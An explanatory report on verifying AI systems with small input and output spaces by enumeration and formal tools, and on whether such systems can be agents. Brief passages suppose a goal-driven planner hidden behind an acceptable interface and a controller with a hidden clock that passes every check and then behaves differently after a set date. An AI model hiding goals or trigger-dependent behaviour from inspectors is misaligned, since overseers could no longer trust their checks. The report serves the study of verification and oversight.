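# AI systems with small input and output spaces: can they be verified, and are they non-agentic?

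## Systems as tables of inputs and outputs

Some AI systems, such as language models, can take almost any text as input and produce almost any text as output. Others have far fewer possible inputs and outputs. A fraud filter, for example, might receive ten yes-or-no facts about a payment and answer "allow", "block" or "ask a person". A system has a *bounded interface* if its possible inputs and outputs are few and fixed in advance. This report examines two claims about such systems. The verification claim is that someone can check the system's behaviour completely, because there are few enough cases to check each one. The agency claim is that the system is not an agent, because a list of answers could describe everything it does, and a list of answers has no goals.

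No single work states the whole argument. Its parts come from research on neural network verification, agent foundations (the theoretical study of what agents are), control theory and AI oversight. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) recommends enforcing the important rules outside an open-ended AI generator, in a small trusted mechanism such as a monitor or a sandbox, so that the small mechanism is the part that must be verified. A forum post, *Super intelligent AIs that don't require alignment*, is closer to the claim about agency. It describes an AI that sees only randomly scrambled graphs, and argues that even a hostile one would find it very hard to act as an agent, because it couldn't know what effect its answer would have once unscrambled.

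The two claims are separate. Suppose an inspector has checked every answer a system can give. Whether the thing producing those answers is an agent remains open: a planner with goals of its own could sit behind a four-way switch and give four-way answers that are all perfectly acceptable. Or suppose the system plainly is no agent. Verification may still fail, because nobody can state which answers are right. A program that picks one of three treatments from ten symptoms has only 1,024 cases, and doctors might disagree about two hundred of them. (For now, take an agent to be a system that steers its surroundings towards particular outcomes across varied conditions.)

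Neither claim settles whether a system is safe. *A system-theoretic, control-inspired view and approach to process safety* (Leveson and Stephanopoulos, 2014) recounts an accident at a chemical reactor in England. A computer controlled the flow of catalyst into the reactor and the flow of cooling water into a condenser that carried heat away. Its specification required it to respond to any fault in the plant by leaving both controls unchanged and sounding an alarm. It did this when a sensor indicated low oil in a gearbox, but the catalyst had just gone in and the computer had only begun to increase the cooling water. The water flow stayed low, the reactor overheated, and a relief valve opened and released the contents into the atmosphere. No component had failed, and the computer would have passed an inspection against its specification.

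### The vocabulary, and a valve

A system's *input space* is the set of all inputs it can receive at one step, and its *output space* is the set of all outputs it can give in that step. Its *history* is the sequence of inputs and outputs up to the present step. Its *policy* is the rule that determines the output for each input, or for each history. A system is *memoryless* if its output depends only on the present input. A *lookup table* is a list that stores an output for each input, with a procedure that only finds the right row, and it can reproduce the policy of any memoryless system.

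A *specification* is a precise statement of which outputs are acceptable for which inputs. *Verification* means establishing that a system meets its specification on every input the specification covers, whereas testing checks only a sample of them. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) describes methods for verifying neural networks that turn a desired property into a mathematical query and settle it for every possible input in some domain. The crudest way to verify a system is *enumeration*, which means running it on every possible input and checking each output.

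A hypothetical controller for the cooling-water valve on a tank reads 10 bits: four for the temperature (16 levels), four for the pressure (16 levels), one for whether a pump is running and one for whether an alarm is on. It sets the valve to closed, one-third open, two-thirds open or fully open. It has no memory, so a table with one row for each of the 2^10 = 1,024 possible inputs describes its whole behaviour. Each setting takes two bits to record, so the table holds 2,048 bits, or 256 bytes, about as much as two or three sentences of plain text.

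How many such tables are there? Each row can hold any of four settings independently of the rest, which gives

4^1024 = 2^2048 ≈ 3 × 10^616

possible policies. The observable universe has fewer than 10^80 atoms, so this can look like bad news for anyone hoping to verify the controller. It isn't. The inspector has one controller to check, and that takes 1,024 checks however many other controllers somebody could have built. Each check reveals one row and so rules out three quarters of the policies still in the running. After 1,024 checks a single policy remains.

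The inspector also doesn't need to know which policy the controller follows, as long as it meets the specification. Suppose the specification requires a fully open valve whenever the temperature is at level 12 or above. That fixes 256 rows and leaves the other 768 free, so about 2.4 × 10^462 different policies satisfy it. Verification establishes that the controller's policy is one of them. The number of possible policies matters to a designer searching blindly for a good one, but not to the inspector.

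### How quickly the table grows

The inspector's work depends mainly on the number of rows, which doubles with each added input bit. Adding outputs adds much less work. A valve with eight settings would need three bits per row instead of two, but the inspector would still make 1,024 checks.

| Input bits | Rows | Time at a million checks per second |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | about a thousandth of a second |
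| 20 | about 1 million | about a second |
| 30 | about 1.1 billion | 18 minutes |
| 40 | about 1.1 × 10^12 | 13 days |
| 54 | about 1.8 × 10^16 | 570 years |
| 64 | about 1.8 × 10^19 | 580,000 years |

The 54-bit row matches an example in Dijkstra's *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970), a circuit in his university's computer that multiplied two 27-bit integers. Testing all 2^54 multiplications, at some tens of microseconds each, would have taken more than 10,000 years. Dijkstra concluded that nobody can convincingly demonstrate such a device's correctness while treating it as a black box, and that the only hope is to use its internal structure. His remark that testing can reveal bugs but never prove their absence follows from this. The remark doesn't apply to the valve controller, because testing all 1,024 rows proves it correct, provided it has no memory and always gives the same answer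 to the same input.

Memory changes the count drastically. *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook on AI, works out the table for a system whose output may depend on everything it has received so far. If the system can receive |P| different inputs at each step and runs for T steps, the table needs

|P| + |P|^2 + … + |P|^T

rows, one for every possible sequence of inputs. (A deterministic system's past outputs follow from its past inputs, so they need no rows of their own.) Over three readings the valve controller already needs 1,074,791,424 rows. Over a minute, at one reading a second, it needs about 4 × 10^180. The textbook puts chess at no fewer than 10^150 rows, and an hour of taxi driving with one camera at roughly 10 to the power of 250 billion. So a small input space does not by itself make for a small table.

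Without a bound on inputs and outputs, verification faces limits other than size. *Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior* (2016) considers computational agents in general and concludes that no general automated procedure can verify an agent's possible actions against an explicit account of which ones are good. Much practical work concerns systems between small tables and unbounded agents, such as the neural networks for aircraft collision avoidance that turn a few measurements into one of a few advisories.

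### Ginsberg's case against universal plans

Because tables are easy to check, one might ask why we don't build every system as a table. AI researchers debated nearly the same question in the late 1980s. In *Universal Plans for Reactive Robots in Unpredictable Environments*, Schoppers (1987) had proposed giving a robot one "universal plan" instead of a new plan for each task. The robot would look at its situation, find the prepared response and carry it out. If somebody knocked over its blocks, it would be in another situation for which a response was ready.

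Ginsberg (1989), in *Universal Planning*, replied that such plans would be impossibly large. He defined a universal plan as an arbitrary function from possible situations to primitive actions, which is a memoryless policy in the terms above. Primitive actions are those the robot can execute at once, so "stop and think" doesn't count as one.

His argument is a matter of counting. Let the robot have n binary sensors and a output wires. There are 2^n situations and 2^a output combinations, hence (2^a)^(2^n) universal plans. Now count the circuits that could implement them. A gate has two inputs and one output, which allows 16 types of gate. In a circuit of g gates, 2g + a connections each need a source, and each has g + n sources to choose from. That gives at most

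16^g × (g + n)^(2g + a)

circuits of size g. If there are fewer circuits than plans, some plans have no circuit of that size. Setting the two counts equal and solving for g, Ginsberg found that a plan should be expected to need on the order of 2^n gates.

The valve controller has n = 10 and a = 2, since two wires can code four settings. By the formula, circuits of 113 gates can implement fewer than one in 8,000 of its possible policies. This is no obstacle, because a 113-gate circuit is tiny. With 20 input bits, the same calculation gives about 59,000 gates, and the number soon becomes unmanageable as more bits are added. Accepting rougher answers doesn't help much. Ginsberg noted that even a circuit that outputs only whether to act, with a = 1, needs on the order of 2^n gates.

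The argument depends on two stated premises. The first is that the sensors are independent, so every combination of readings can occur. The second is that the sensors together provide enough information to determine the right action. The argument depends at least as much on an unstated premise, that the plan a robot needs is about as complicated as a function picked at random.

Ginsberg granted that a useful plan might be far smaller than average, since a sensor could in principle report "take action 1 now", but in that case some other process has done the planning and built it into the sensor. He also allowed that approximate plans suit tasks such as playing a video game, and that preparing for all the reasonably likely contingencies is practical. But he denied that an agent could prepare for everything, and held that in general it would have to observe its situation and reason about it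 before acting.

### What structure buys

The replies challenged the unstated premise. In *Penguins Can Make Cake*, Chapman (1989) pointed out that the counting argument applies to arbitrary functions in general, and would also show that vision is impossible, because vision would take computation exponential in the number of pixels. But real tasks have structure that a program can exploit.

Chapman used one of Ginsberg's examples, in which nine lettered blocks must be stacked to spell "fruitcake", a problem with more than 9! = 362,880 situations. He wrote a program called Blockhead that copies any stack of blocks it can see, and ran it with 45 blocks, which have about 10^56 arrangements. Its central circuit has 152 gates. A visual system keeps a few movable markers on the scene and outputs what lies under each. To copy a stack, Blockhead marks the bottom block, finds another block with the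 same letter, moves anything on top of that block to the table, puts the block in place and moves up to the next one. It never identifies the blocks it clears away, because they make no difference to what it should do next. Most of the 10^56 arrangements differ only in such irrelevant details.

This is a good answer to the counting argument, but it makes some concessions. The markers are a form of memory, so Blockhead isn't a memoryless table, and Chapman gave this as his second reason why the argument doesn't apply. Blockhead also relies heavily on its visual system, which read the blocks directly from the simulation's data instead of from an image. That is close to the specially made sensors Ginsberg had complained about.

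Schoppers (1989) defended the tables more directly in *In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches*, describing them as stored reactions to whole classes of situations, which use more memory to save time. In *Estimating Reaction Plan Size*, Schoppers (1994) rejected outright the premise that inputs are independent. N blocks have about N^N states, but actual universal plans for the blocks grow only as N^3. For nine blocks, that is about 387 million states, against a plan size of 729 times some constant. The plans stay small because they use variables, so one rule about "the block on top of x" covers every block.

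*On the Size of Reactive Plans* (Jonsson and Bäckström, 1996) shows that some quite simple and highly structured planning problems have no universal plan that is small, fast and guaranteed to reach the goal eventually whenever it is reachable, unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses, which complexity theorists widely believe it does not. "Small" and "fast" here mean that the plan's size and running time grow no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem. The task becomes trivial if either of these two requirements is dropped. A gigantic decision tree is fast but not small, and a planner that works out a shortest plan at every step and outputs only its first action is small but not fast. The two can have the same policy, though one looks it up and the other plans, and this difference will matter a lot for the agency claim.

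Chess, the harder of Ginsberg's examples, needs a universal plan that covers every reply an opponent might make, sensible or not. Similar positions can need very different moves, so he saw no reason to expect a compact plan. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, came surprisingly close to building one. They took about 530 million positions from human games, had the search-based engine Stockfish 16 rate every legal move, and trained a neural network of 270 million parameters to predict the ratings. The network plays without explicit search, and it reached a blitz rating of 2895 against humans on Lichess, which is grandmaster level. It also solved 95.4% of a set of puzzles, which memorising positions can't explain, because only 1.33% of the puzzle positions had appeared in its training data.

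Searching at run time still improves play. The chess network in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) rates 1,658 when it plays its first choice and 3,251 when it may run 100,000 searches per move. The searchless players also got their skill from earlier searching. Stockfish took about 8,864 days of computation to produce the ratings for Ruoss and colleagues, and *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) describes such networks generally as imitations of a stronger but slower teacher. *Ginsberg Replies to Chapman and Schoppers* (1989) draws a related distinction between plans that specify an action for every situation and plans that cover only some situations and mainly store the results of earlier planning.

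This compression makes a policy easier to build or store, but it doesn't reduce the number of cases to check. Blockhead's circuit has only 152 gates, but its blocks have 10^56 arrangements, so an inspector who wants to be sure of every one must reason about the circuit, as Dijkstra advised. The memoryless valve controller has only 1,024 rows, so the inspector can check them all without knowing whether it contains 256 bytes of stored settings or a network of 270 million parameters.

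## When checking every case is feasible

The valve controller is small in every respect. It reads only ten bits, which gives 1,024 possible inputs, and it has no memory. Real systems are often small in one respect and large in another. A thermostat reads one variable, the temperature, but in theory that variable can take infinitely many values. A device that receives one bit a second has only two possible inputs at each step, but if it stores them all, an hour of operation has 2^3600 possible histories. So "small" might describe the number of possible inputs, the number of input variables or the length of the history, and the amount of work for an inspector depends heavily on which one is meant.

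### Few possible inputs

Much of the research on checking small neural networks uses ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft on how to avoid collisions. Its designers modelled an encounter between two aircraft as a decision problem under uncertainty. For each situation, they scored five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The scores filled a table of about two gigabytes, too large for practical flight hardware. Engineers then trained 45 small neural networks to imitate the table, and these took up only 2.4 megabytes.

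This made the system harder to check because the table had a finite number of rows, whereas the networks accept any real numbers and interpolate between the rows. Other researchers wrote ten safety properties for the networks, such as a rule that the advisory should be "strong right" when a nearby intruder approaches from the left. They also built verifiers, programs that analyse a network's internal computation to prove a property over a whole range of inputs. The early verifiers were slow, and it was 2020 before one could handle four of the properties within ten minutes per case. That verifier still needed 1.7 hours for another property.

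Jia and Rinard (2021), in *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization*, went back to the rows of the table. Each network takes five inputs. In the table, the distance to the intruder has 32 possible values, the direction to the intruder 41, the intruder's heading 41, and the speed of each aircraft 4. (Two more quantities, the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation and the previous advisory, determine which network to use.) Jia and Rinard put a rounding step q in front of the network f, so that the new system computes

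f_q(x) = f(q(x))

where q moves each input to the nearest value in the table. However many real-valued inputs the sensors could produce, the network itself now receives only

32 × 41 × 41 × 4 × 4 = 860,672

different ones. To verify any property, they run the network on all of these and check each answer.

The original developers could not release their training data for regulatory reasons, so Jia and Rinard generated a similar table with open-source software and trained two networks of their own. The small one has five hidden layers of 50 neurons, and the large one has seven hidden layers of 100. They compared enumeration with ReluVal, a verifier from 2018, on the property that usually takes verifiers longest. This property covers only 60 of the grid points.

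| | Small network | Large network |
|---|---|---|
| Enumeration, all 860,672 points | 0.384 s | 0.866 s |
| Enumeration, the 60 points of one property | 0.002 s | 0.002 s |
| ReluVal, the same property | 0.622 s | 171.239 s |
| Same advisory as the table | 96.87% | 98.54% |

The larger network made ReluVal 275 times slower but full enumeration only about twice as slow. Enumeration just runs the network on each input, and a network with more neurons takes a little longer to run. A verifier has to work out how a range of inputs spreads through all the layers, which can become much harder as the network grows. At the larger network's speed, checking all 35 combinations of the two remaining quantities (about 30 million inputs) would take roughly half a minute.

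The comparison somewhat favors enumeration, because ReluVal proves the property for every real-valued input in the region, while enumeration checks only 60 points. Those points are enough only because Jia and Rinard added a step that rounds the inputs. The system rounds the intruder's direction to the nearest 9 degrees, so it treats an intruder 13 degrees to the left as if it were at 9 degrees, and one at 14 degrees as if it were at 18. Enumeration proves the property for this rounded system. If the manufacturer left out the rounding step, the same 860,672 runs would be a large test of the original network but would prove nothing about the inputs in between.

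Jia and Rinard rely on earlier simulations for evidence that the aircraft still flies safely with such coarse inputs. In those simulations, looking up the nearest row of the table gave effective advice. Jia and Rinard didn't simulate flights with their own networks. The small network agrees with the table at 96.87% of grid points, so it gives a different recommendation at about 27,000 of them. Enumeration can list all of these points, but somebody would have to decide which disagreements matter.

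Enumeration has an advantage unrelated to speed, which is that the inspector can run the exact program that will be deployed on each possible input, so the check includes any rounding. Verifiers usually treat a network as a function on exact real numbers, but hardware rounds its calculations. *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić, 2020) describes how researchers exploited this difference to construct inputs that broke a network's deployed version after a verifier had proved the idealised version robust.

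All this assumes that the system always gives the same answer to the same input. Many AI systems choose their answers partly at random, so one run per input isn't enough. If a system answers some input badly one time in a thousand, the inspector needs about 3,000 runs on that input for a 95% chance of seeing a bad answer. The valve controller would need three million runs, which would still take only seconds, but they would provide statistical evidence rather than proof. An inspector who controls the source of randomness can do better by treating it as one more input.

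### What verifiers can do now

ReluVal's time of 171 seconds is out of date. Since 2020, researchers have compared verifiers at an annual competition, VNN-COMP, which runs all the tools on hardware of equal cost. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and the tool has to prove the property or find an input that violates it. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) ranked seven tools, with α,β-CROWN in first place. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) ranked thirteen, and α,β-CROWN won again, settling 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%. The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108. Its developers created it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

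The competition still includes the ACAS Xu networks. The organisers use 186 combinations of network and property, and allow 116 seconds for each. When researchers first tried these, runs took anywhere from seconds to days, and some never finished. The networks have about 13,000 parameters each and are now among the smaller ones in the competition, which also includes an image classifier with 138 million.

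The best tools work by bounding and splitting. Take a tiny network with one input x between 0 and 2, whose output is

max(0, x) − max(0, x − 1)

and suppose the property is that the output never exceeds 1.5. The first term lies between 0 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1, so the output must lie between −1 and 2. This bound is too loose to prove the property, even though the true maximum is 1. The verifier therefore splits the range. For x between 0 and 1, the same calculation puts the output between 0 and 1, which is fine. For x between 1 and 2 it still allows an output of 2, so the verifier splits again at 1.5, and now each half allows at most 1.5. Three ranges have covered infinitely many inputs. Actual tools calculate tighter bounds and can also split on whether a particular neuron is switched on, but the principle is the same. In effect they enumerate regions instead of points, and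 with luck they can dismiss most of the input space in a few large pieces.

Verifiers don't always reach an answer in time. One set of problems in the 2026 competition used image classifiers that their developer had trained specifically to be provably robust. α,β-CROWN failed to reach an answer within 1,000 seconds on 2,994 of 60,000 tasks with these classifiers, and on the hardest network it ran out of time on 14.33% of tasks.

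Verifiers also have bugs. Eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as wrong or as lacking a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN gave only one, but NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94, and the last-placed tool gave 955, partly because of a late programming error. The organisers generally don't know the right answers beforehand, so they usually discover a false proof only when another tool finds a counterexample. To catch more errors, they now include problems with deliberately hidden counterexamples, and in the longer term Ladner and colleagues want to require tools to output proofs of their positive answers. An enumeration program, by contrast, is a loop of a few lines that almost anyone can check, so it remains the better choice when the possible inputs are few, however good verifiers become.

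### Few input variables

Is a network with only a few inputs still easy to check if those inputs are unrounded real numbers? The networks considered here consist of ReLU neurons. A ReLU neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, then outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Each neuron therefore has a boundary at which it switches on.

With one input variable, the boundary of each neuron in the first layer is a point. A layer of n neurons cuts the line of possible inputs into at most n + 1 intervals. Within each interval the network's output is a straight line, so the inspector needs to check only the ends. With two input variables the boundaries are lines, and 50 lines cut a plane into at most 1,276 pieces. With five variables, 50 boundaries can make about 2.4 million pieces. In general the number of pieces grows like n^d, where d is the number of input variables, and every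 further hidden layer can cut each piece into about n^d smaller ones.

Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2026), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, analyse the obvious method, which is to list all the pieces. Their algorithm starts with the whole input space as one piece and goes through the hidden layers in order, cutting every piece along the boundaries of that layer's neurons and recording the linear formula that holds on each new piece. At the end, linear programming, a standard and fast technique, finds the worst output on each piece. For a network with ℓ layers (counting the output layer), d input variables and at most n neurons in any hidden layer, the running time is about

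n^((ℓ−1)d)

times a factor that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. An original ACAS Xu network has five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 neurons, for which the formula gives 50^30, or about 9 × 10^50. This is an upper limit, and a trained network may have far fewer pieces. But the grid has only 860,672 points. For an inspector, having few possible values is worth much more than having few variables.

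Froese and colleagues prove that no method can do substantially better in the worst case, assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used conjecture that a basic logic puzzle called 3-SAT takes time exponential in its number of variables. The exponent in the running time has to grow in proportion to the number of inputs if the depth is fixed, and in proportion to the depth if the number of inputs is fixed.

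They also prove that the problem is "W-hard" in the number of input variables, d. Roughly, this means that almost certainly no method can confine the effect of d to a separate factor, as in 2^d × n, where n is the problem's size. With n = 1,000 and d = 5, such a method would take 32,000 steps. The methods that remain have d in the exponent of the problem's size, as in n^d, which comes to 10^15 steps for the same numbers. A method of the faster kind is so unlikely because it would also yield such methods for a large family of problems, where researchers have long failed to find any. With more layers, verification becomes hard for higher levels of this family, which researchers believe to be harder still.

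The proof uses a well-known hard problem, which can be described with teams of people. Suppose there are five teams, and the task is to choose one person from each so that all five know one another. Froese and colleagues build a network with one input variable per team. They assign each person a whole number so that no two pairs of people have the same sum. The network's output is a score, with one point for each variable that equals the number of someone in its team, and one point for each pair of variables whose sum belongs to two people who know one another. A correct choice scores 5 + 10 = 15 points, and if none exists, no input scores more than 14. So anyone who could quickly verify that the output stays below 15 could quickly solve the team problem. The network has only one hidden layer, and its weights are neither large nor numerous, so requiring simple weights would not make verification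 easy.

If the network's depth can grow, verification is NP-hard even with a single input variable. A fast general method would therefore also quickly solve a wide range of search problems that have no known fast method. The difficulty arises because one number can encode many choices. For example, 417,052,960 encodes the choices 417, 52 and 960 when read in groups of three digits. In the network that Froese and colleagues construct, the first layers extract such groups one after another, and the remaining layers test whether the choices satisfy a logical formula.

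A single 32-bit input has at most 4.3 billion values, so an inspector running a million checks a second can test them all in 72 minutes. The network can be any depth, because extra layers make each run longer without adding inputs to check. The hard cases need numbers with more and more digits. Five 32-bit inputs have 2^160 combinations, which is too many to check, so the inspector has to round the inputs or hope that a verifier can exploit the network's structure.

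These theorems concern worst cases, but verification can remain hard even without unlikely coincidences among the weights. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) examines specially built networks with a little random noise added to every weight. Under a standard assumption of complexity theory, no exact verifier can be fast on average for every such network. These networks have many inputs, though. Soltanalian does not claim that trained networks are typically hard to verify, and the competition's results suggest that many aren't.

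A quantized network does its arithmetic with whole numbers that have a fixed number of bits, so it has finitely many possible inputs. Henzinger and colleagues nevertheless prove that verifying quantized networks is PSPACE-hard, which seems at first to contradict the case for enumeration. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes, and researchers believe that its hardest problems are harder than those in NP. Verifying the same kind of network with exact real numbers is only NP-complete. Rounding therefore seems to make the problem harder here, although it made the problem easy for Jia and Rinard.

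The explanation is the size of the inputs. The proof translates logical formulas with k variables of the type "for every value of x" into networks whose inputs are each 2^k bits wide. With k = 20, an input has about a million bits, and so 2^1,048,576 possible values. The theorem is about how the work grows with the length of the problem's description. The problem still counts as small because its description only has to include the width, and the number 1,048,576 takes just 21 bits to write down. Enumeration takes time proportional to the number of possible inputs, which is feasible for 860,672 inputs but not for 2^1,048,576.

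Henzinger and colleagues also show that verifiers can work where enumeration is infeasible. They checked whether small changes to a picture of a handwritten digit could alter a quantized network's answer. If each of the 784 pixels may move one step up or down, there are up to 3^784, or about 10^374, possible pictures for each digit. Their tool settled all 99 of these cases. When they allowed four steps, it settled 54 cases, or 55.7% of those they tried.

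### Short histories

If a system remembers all its past inputs, the number of input histories to check multiplies with every step. Ten bits of input a step for ten steps give 2^100 histories, which would take about 4 × 10^16 years to check at a million a second. With one bit a step, twenty steps give only about one million histories. Short sequences of very small inputs are therefore manageable, but a system that runs all day produces much longer ones.

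But most simple machines don't remember their whole history. Suppose the valve controller gets ten bits of memory. It then has 1,024 possible internal states, and what it does next depends only on its state and its present input. There are 2^10 × 2^10 = 2^20 pairs of state and input, or about a million. For each pair, the inspector sets the memory, supplies the input, and records the output and the new state. The whole test takes about a second. Every history, no matter how long, is a chain of these steps, so the inspector has seen every step the controller can take.

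This is enough to verify any rule about single steps, for example that the valve opens fully whenever the temperature is at level 12 or above, whatever the memory contains. If some pairs break the rule, the controller may still never break it in operation, because it may never enter those states. The inspector can find which states it can reach by following the recorded steps from the state it is in when switched on. The inspector needs access to the memory, and the method is feasible only when the memory is tiny. With 40 bits of memory and ten bits of input, there are 2^50 pairs, which would take 36 years to check.

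But the tank's owner probably cares about something else, such as whether the pressure ever exceeds level 14. A list of the controller's steps can't settle this, because the answer depends on how the tank responds to the valve, so the inspector also needs a model of the tank. If a model with 4,096 states is good enough, the controller and the tank together have 2^22 joint states, about four million. A program can start from the possible initial states, add every joint state that may come next, and repeat this until it finds no new ones. If the pressure is at level 14 or below in all of them, it never exceeds level 14 in the model. At the English chemical reactor, the instruction to leave both controls unchanged after a fault was harmless if one considered only the computer's own steps. An inspector would have needed a model of the heat in the reactor to see the danger.

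ACAS Xu has a small memory of this kind, since the previous advisory helps determine which network it uses next. Running through all 30 million combinations would therefore cover each individual step of the system. But whether two aircraft stay apart also depends on how fast they turn, how long the pilot or autopilot takes to respond, and what the intruder does, none of which is in the networks.

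Some problems at VNN-COMP do include the surroundings. In one set, which Ladner and colleagues describe, the researchers merged the controller, the system it controls and a proposed set of safe states into a single network. The tools have to prove that no state in the set violates the safety constraints, and that the system never leaves the set in one step. If both hold, the system stays safe for any number of steps, so nobody needs to check long histories. For a similar problem about a small drone, the proposers replaced the equations of flight with a neural network trained to approximate them, so that the tools wouldn't have to deal with trigonometric functions. A proof then applies only to the approximation, and experiments are needed to find out how well it matches a real drone.

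### Specifications and missing inputs

A complete list of a system's answers is useful only to someone who can say which answers are acceptable, and this is easy to get wrong. Jia and Rinard describe the hardest property in their experiment in two conflicting ways. They first say the network must output "strong left" even though the previous advisory was "weak right", but later describe the check as confirming that the network outputs "weak right" at all 60 points. This is probably a slip in the text, but a program with the wrong rule in it would have finished in the same 0.002 seconds, and the enumeration would not have revealed the mistake.

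The ten ACAS Xu properties are also far from a full specification. The one about "strong left" covers 60 of 860,672 grid points, or 0.007%. The original table could serve as the specification, since it contains a best advisory for every point, but both of Jia and Rinard's networks fail against it. How badly they fail depends on the thousands of points where they disagree with the table. At some of these, two advisories may have had nearly equal scores, while at others the network may be sending the aircraft the wrong way. If an expert needed ten seconds for each, the small network's 27,000 disagreements would take 75 hours to judge. At that rate, judging all 860,672 answers from scratch would take more than a year of full-time work, and a list of 10^8 answers would take about 140 people a year. The computer needed less than a second to produce the answers, so nearly all the time would go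 into judging them.

A small output space makes each answer easier to judge. An expert can judge "strong left" in a few seconds, and can often write a rule that judges thousands of such answers at once. An essay or a long computer program would take much longer to assess, unless it comes in a form that a simple program can check, as a formal proof does. But a small output space does little to reduce the number of cases. Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024) prove in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks* that, unless P = NP, verification has no fast general method even for networks with two layers and a single output. Verification also needs to cover every output that the rest of the system uses. An ACAS Xu network produces five numerical scores, and the developers wanted these, not just the best advisory, to help cope with uncertain measurements, so checking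 only the advisory would leave part of the network's output unchecked.

The inspector also has to know that the list of inputs is complete, and in the aircraft example it is not. The 60 points are the grid points inside the region that the property covers. At the edge of that region, the intruder's direction is −0.4 radians, and the nearest value on the grid is about −0.47, which lies outside. An aircraft in this position would get the answer for a grid point that is not among the 60. Running all 860,672 points and working out which of them the region's inputs round to would fix this. Jia and Rinard left out another of the ten properties because it applies only at speeds of 1,145 or more, and the highest speed in their table is 200. An inspector who checked only the grid points in that property's region would find none, and would pass the property without running the system.

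These gaps are at least visible in the numbers. An input that nobody listed is harder to notice. The inputs of ACAS Xu describe only one intruder, so a second one doesn't change the numbers the network receives, though it may change the best advisory. Or suppose the valve controller contains a clock and behaves differently after a certain date. It would pass all 1,024 checks today. If the inspector knows about the clock and can set it, a 32-bit clock increases the 1,024 rows to 2^42, which take 51 days to check at a million a second. If the inspector doesn't know about it, no number of checks on the ten listed bits can rule out a hidden clock, so somebody has to open the controller and look at how it works.

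## What it means to call a system an agent

Researchers disagree about what "agent" means, so whether the valve controller is one depends partly on the definition. In *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, Bent (2025) quotes a statement in a 1999 textbook that the term had no universally accepted definition, and argues that language models have added to the confusion. Bent proposes that an agent must, at minimum, have a measurable and lasting effect on its environment, pursue goals through multi-step plans, and maintain a representation of its environment between interactions.

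On these requirements the agency claim is true of every memoryless system, because such a system carries nothing over to the next step. But this is a rather cheap victory. Someone who has just lost to the searchless chess network of Ruoss and colleagues may not care that it fails a requirement about memory. It is more useful to ask what each definition picks out, and to try them all on the same four cases:

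- A thermostat turns the heater on when the room is colder than its setting.
- A wall-follower gets through a maze by keeping to the left wall.
- A go-playing network looks at the board and proposes a move at once, without searching through possible continuations.
- A table lists the best action for every situation, which somebody has calculated in advance.

### Explaining behaviour by a goal

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished two ways of predicting what a thing will do. With the physical stance, one works out the result from the thing's construction and the laws of physics. With the intentional stance, one treats the thing as a rational agent and predicts that it will act on the beliefs and desires it would have. The physical stance works better for a falling stone, because Newton's laws explain why its path is a parabola and a "desire" to reach the ground would not. The intentional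 stance usually works better for animals.

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turned this idea into a calculation. A device description gives a system's outputs directly as a function of its inputs. An agent description gives a function that the system optimises, such as the chance of winning a game. Every system can have both kinds of description, so Orseau and colleagues compare how well each kind predicts the outputs an observer has seen.

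Suppose the system received inputs x and gave outputs y. The observer has a list of possible devices, each of which gives the outputs y some probability. The average of these probabilities, weighted by how plausible each device was beforehand, is M_d(y | x). The same kind of average over a list of possible agents with different goals is M_g(y | x). If the observer initially considers "device" and "agent" equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

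P(agent | x, y) = M_g(y | x) / (M_d(y | x) + M_g(y | x))

For example, if the agents give the observed outputs an average probability of one in 1,000 and the devices one in 9,000, the system is an agent with probability 90%.

Orseau and colleagues tried this in a simulated grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The experimenter chooses the path of a triangle that moves up, down, left or right. Described as a device, the triangle reacts to its last action and to whatever is in the cell ahead, which can be a wall, an empty space or one of the balloons. That makes 4 × 6 = 24 contexts with four possible actions in each, so there are 4^24 (about 2.8 × 10^14) deterministic devices, each a lookup table with 24 rows. Described as an agent, the triangle aims to reach one particular balloon, so there are only four possible goals. Both descriptions allow some deviation from the table or the goal.

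The observer doesn't have to go through the tables one at a time. The average over all devices, including those that act partly at random, reduces to a simple formula. In any context, the predicted probability of an action is

(times the triangle has taken this action here + 1) / (visits to this context + 4)

In a new context, each action gets a probability of 1/4. After six identical choices, that choice gets a probability of 7/10. For the agent description, the observer uses the map to calculate the best moves towards each balloon from every cell, then counts how often the triangle made one of them.

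Each score below is the negative logarithm of the probability of the whole path under each description, so a lower score means a better prediction. The odds follow from the difference between the scores.

| Path | Device score | Agent score | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | 290 million to 1 for device |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | 940 to 1 for agent |
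| To the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 | 98,000 to 1 for agent |
| Turning whenever a wall is ahead | 20.09 | 45.55 | 110 billion to 1 for device |
| Towards one balloon, then off to the green one | 64.49 | 92.14 | 1 trillion to 1 for device |
| The same path, if agents may switch goals | 64.49 | 30.30 | 700 trillion to 1 for agent |
| 100 random steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | 12 to 1 for device |

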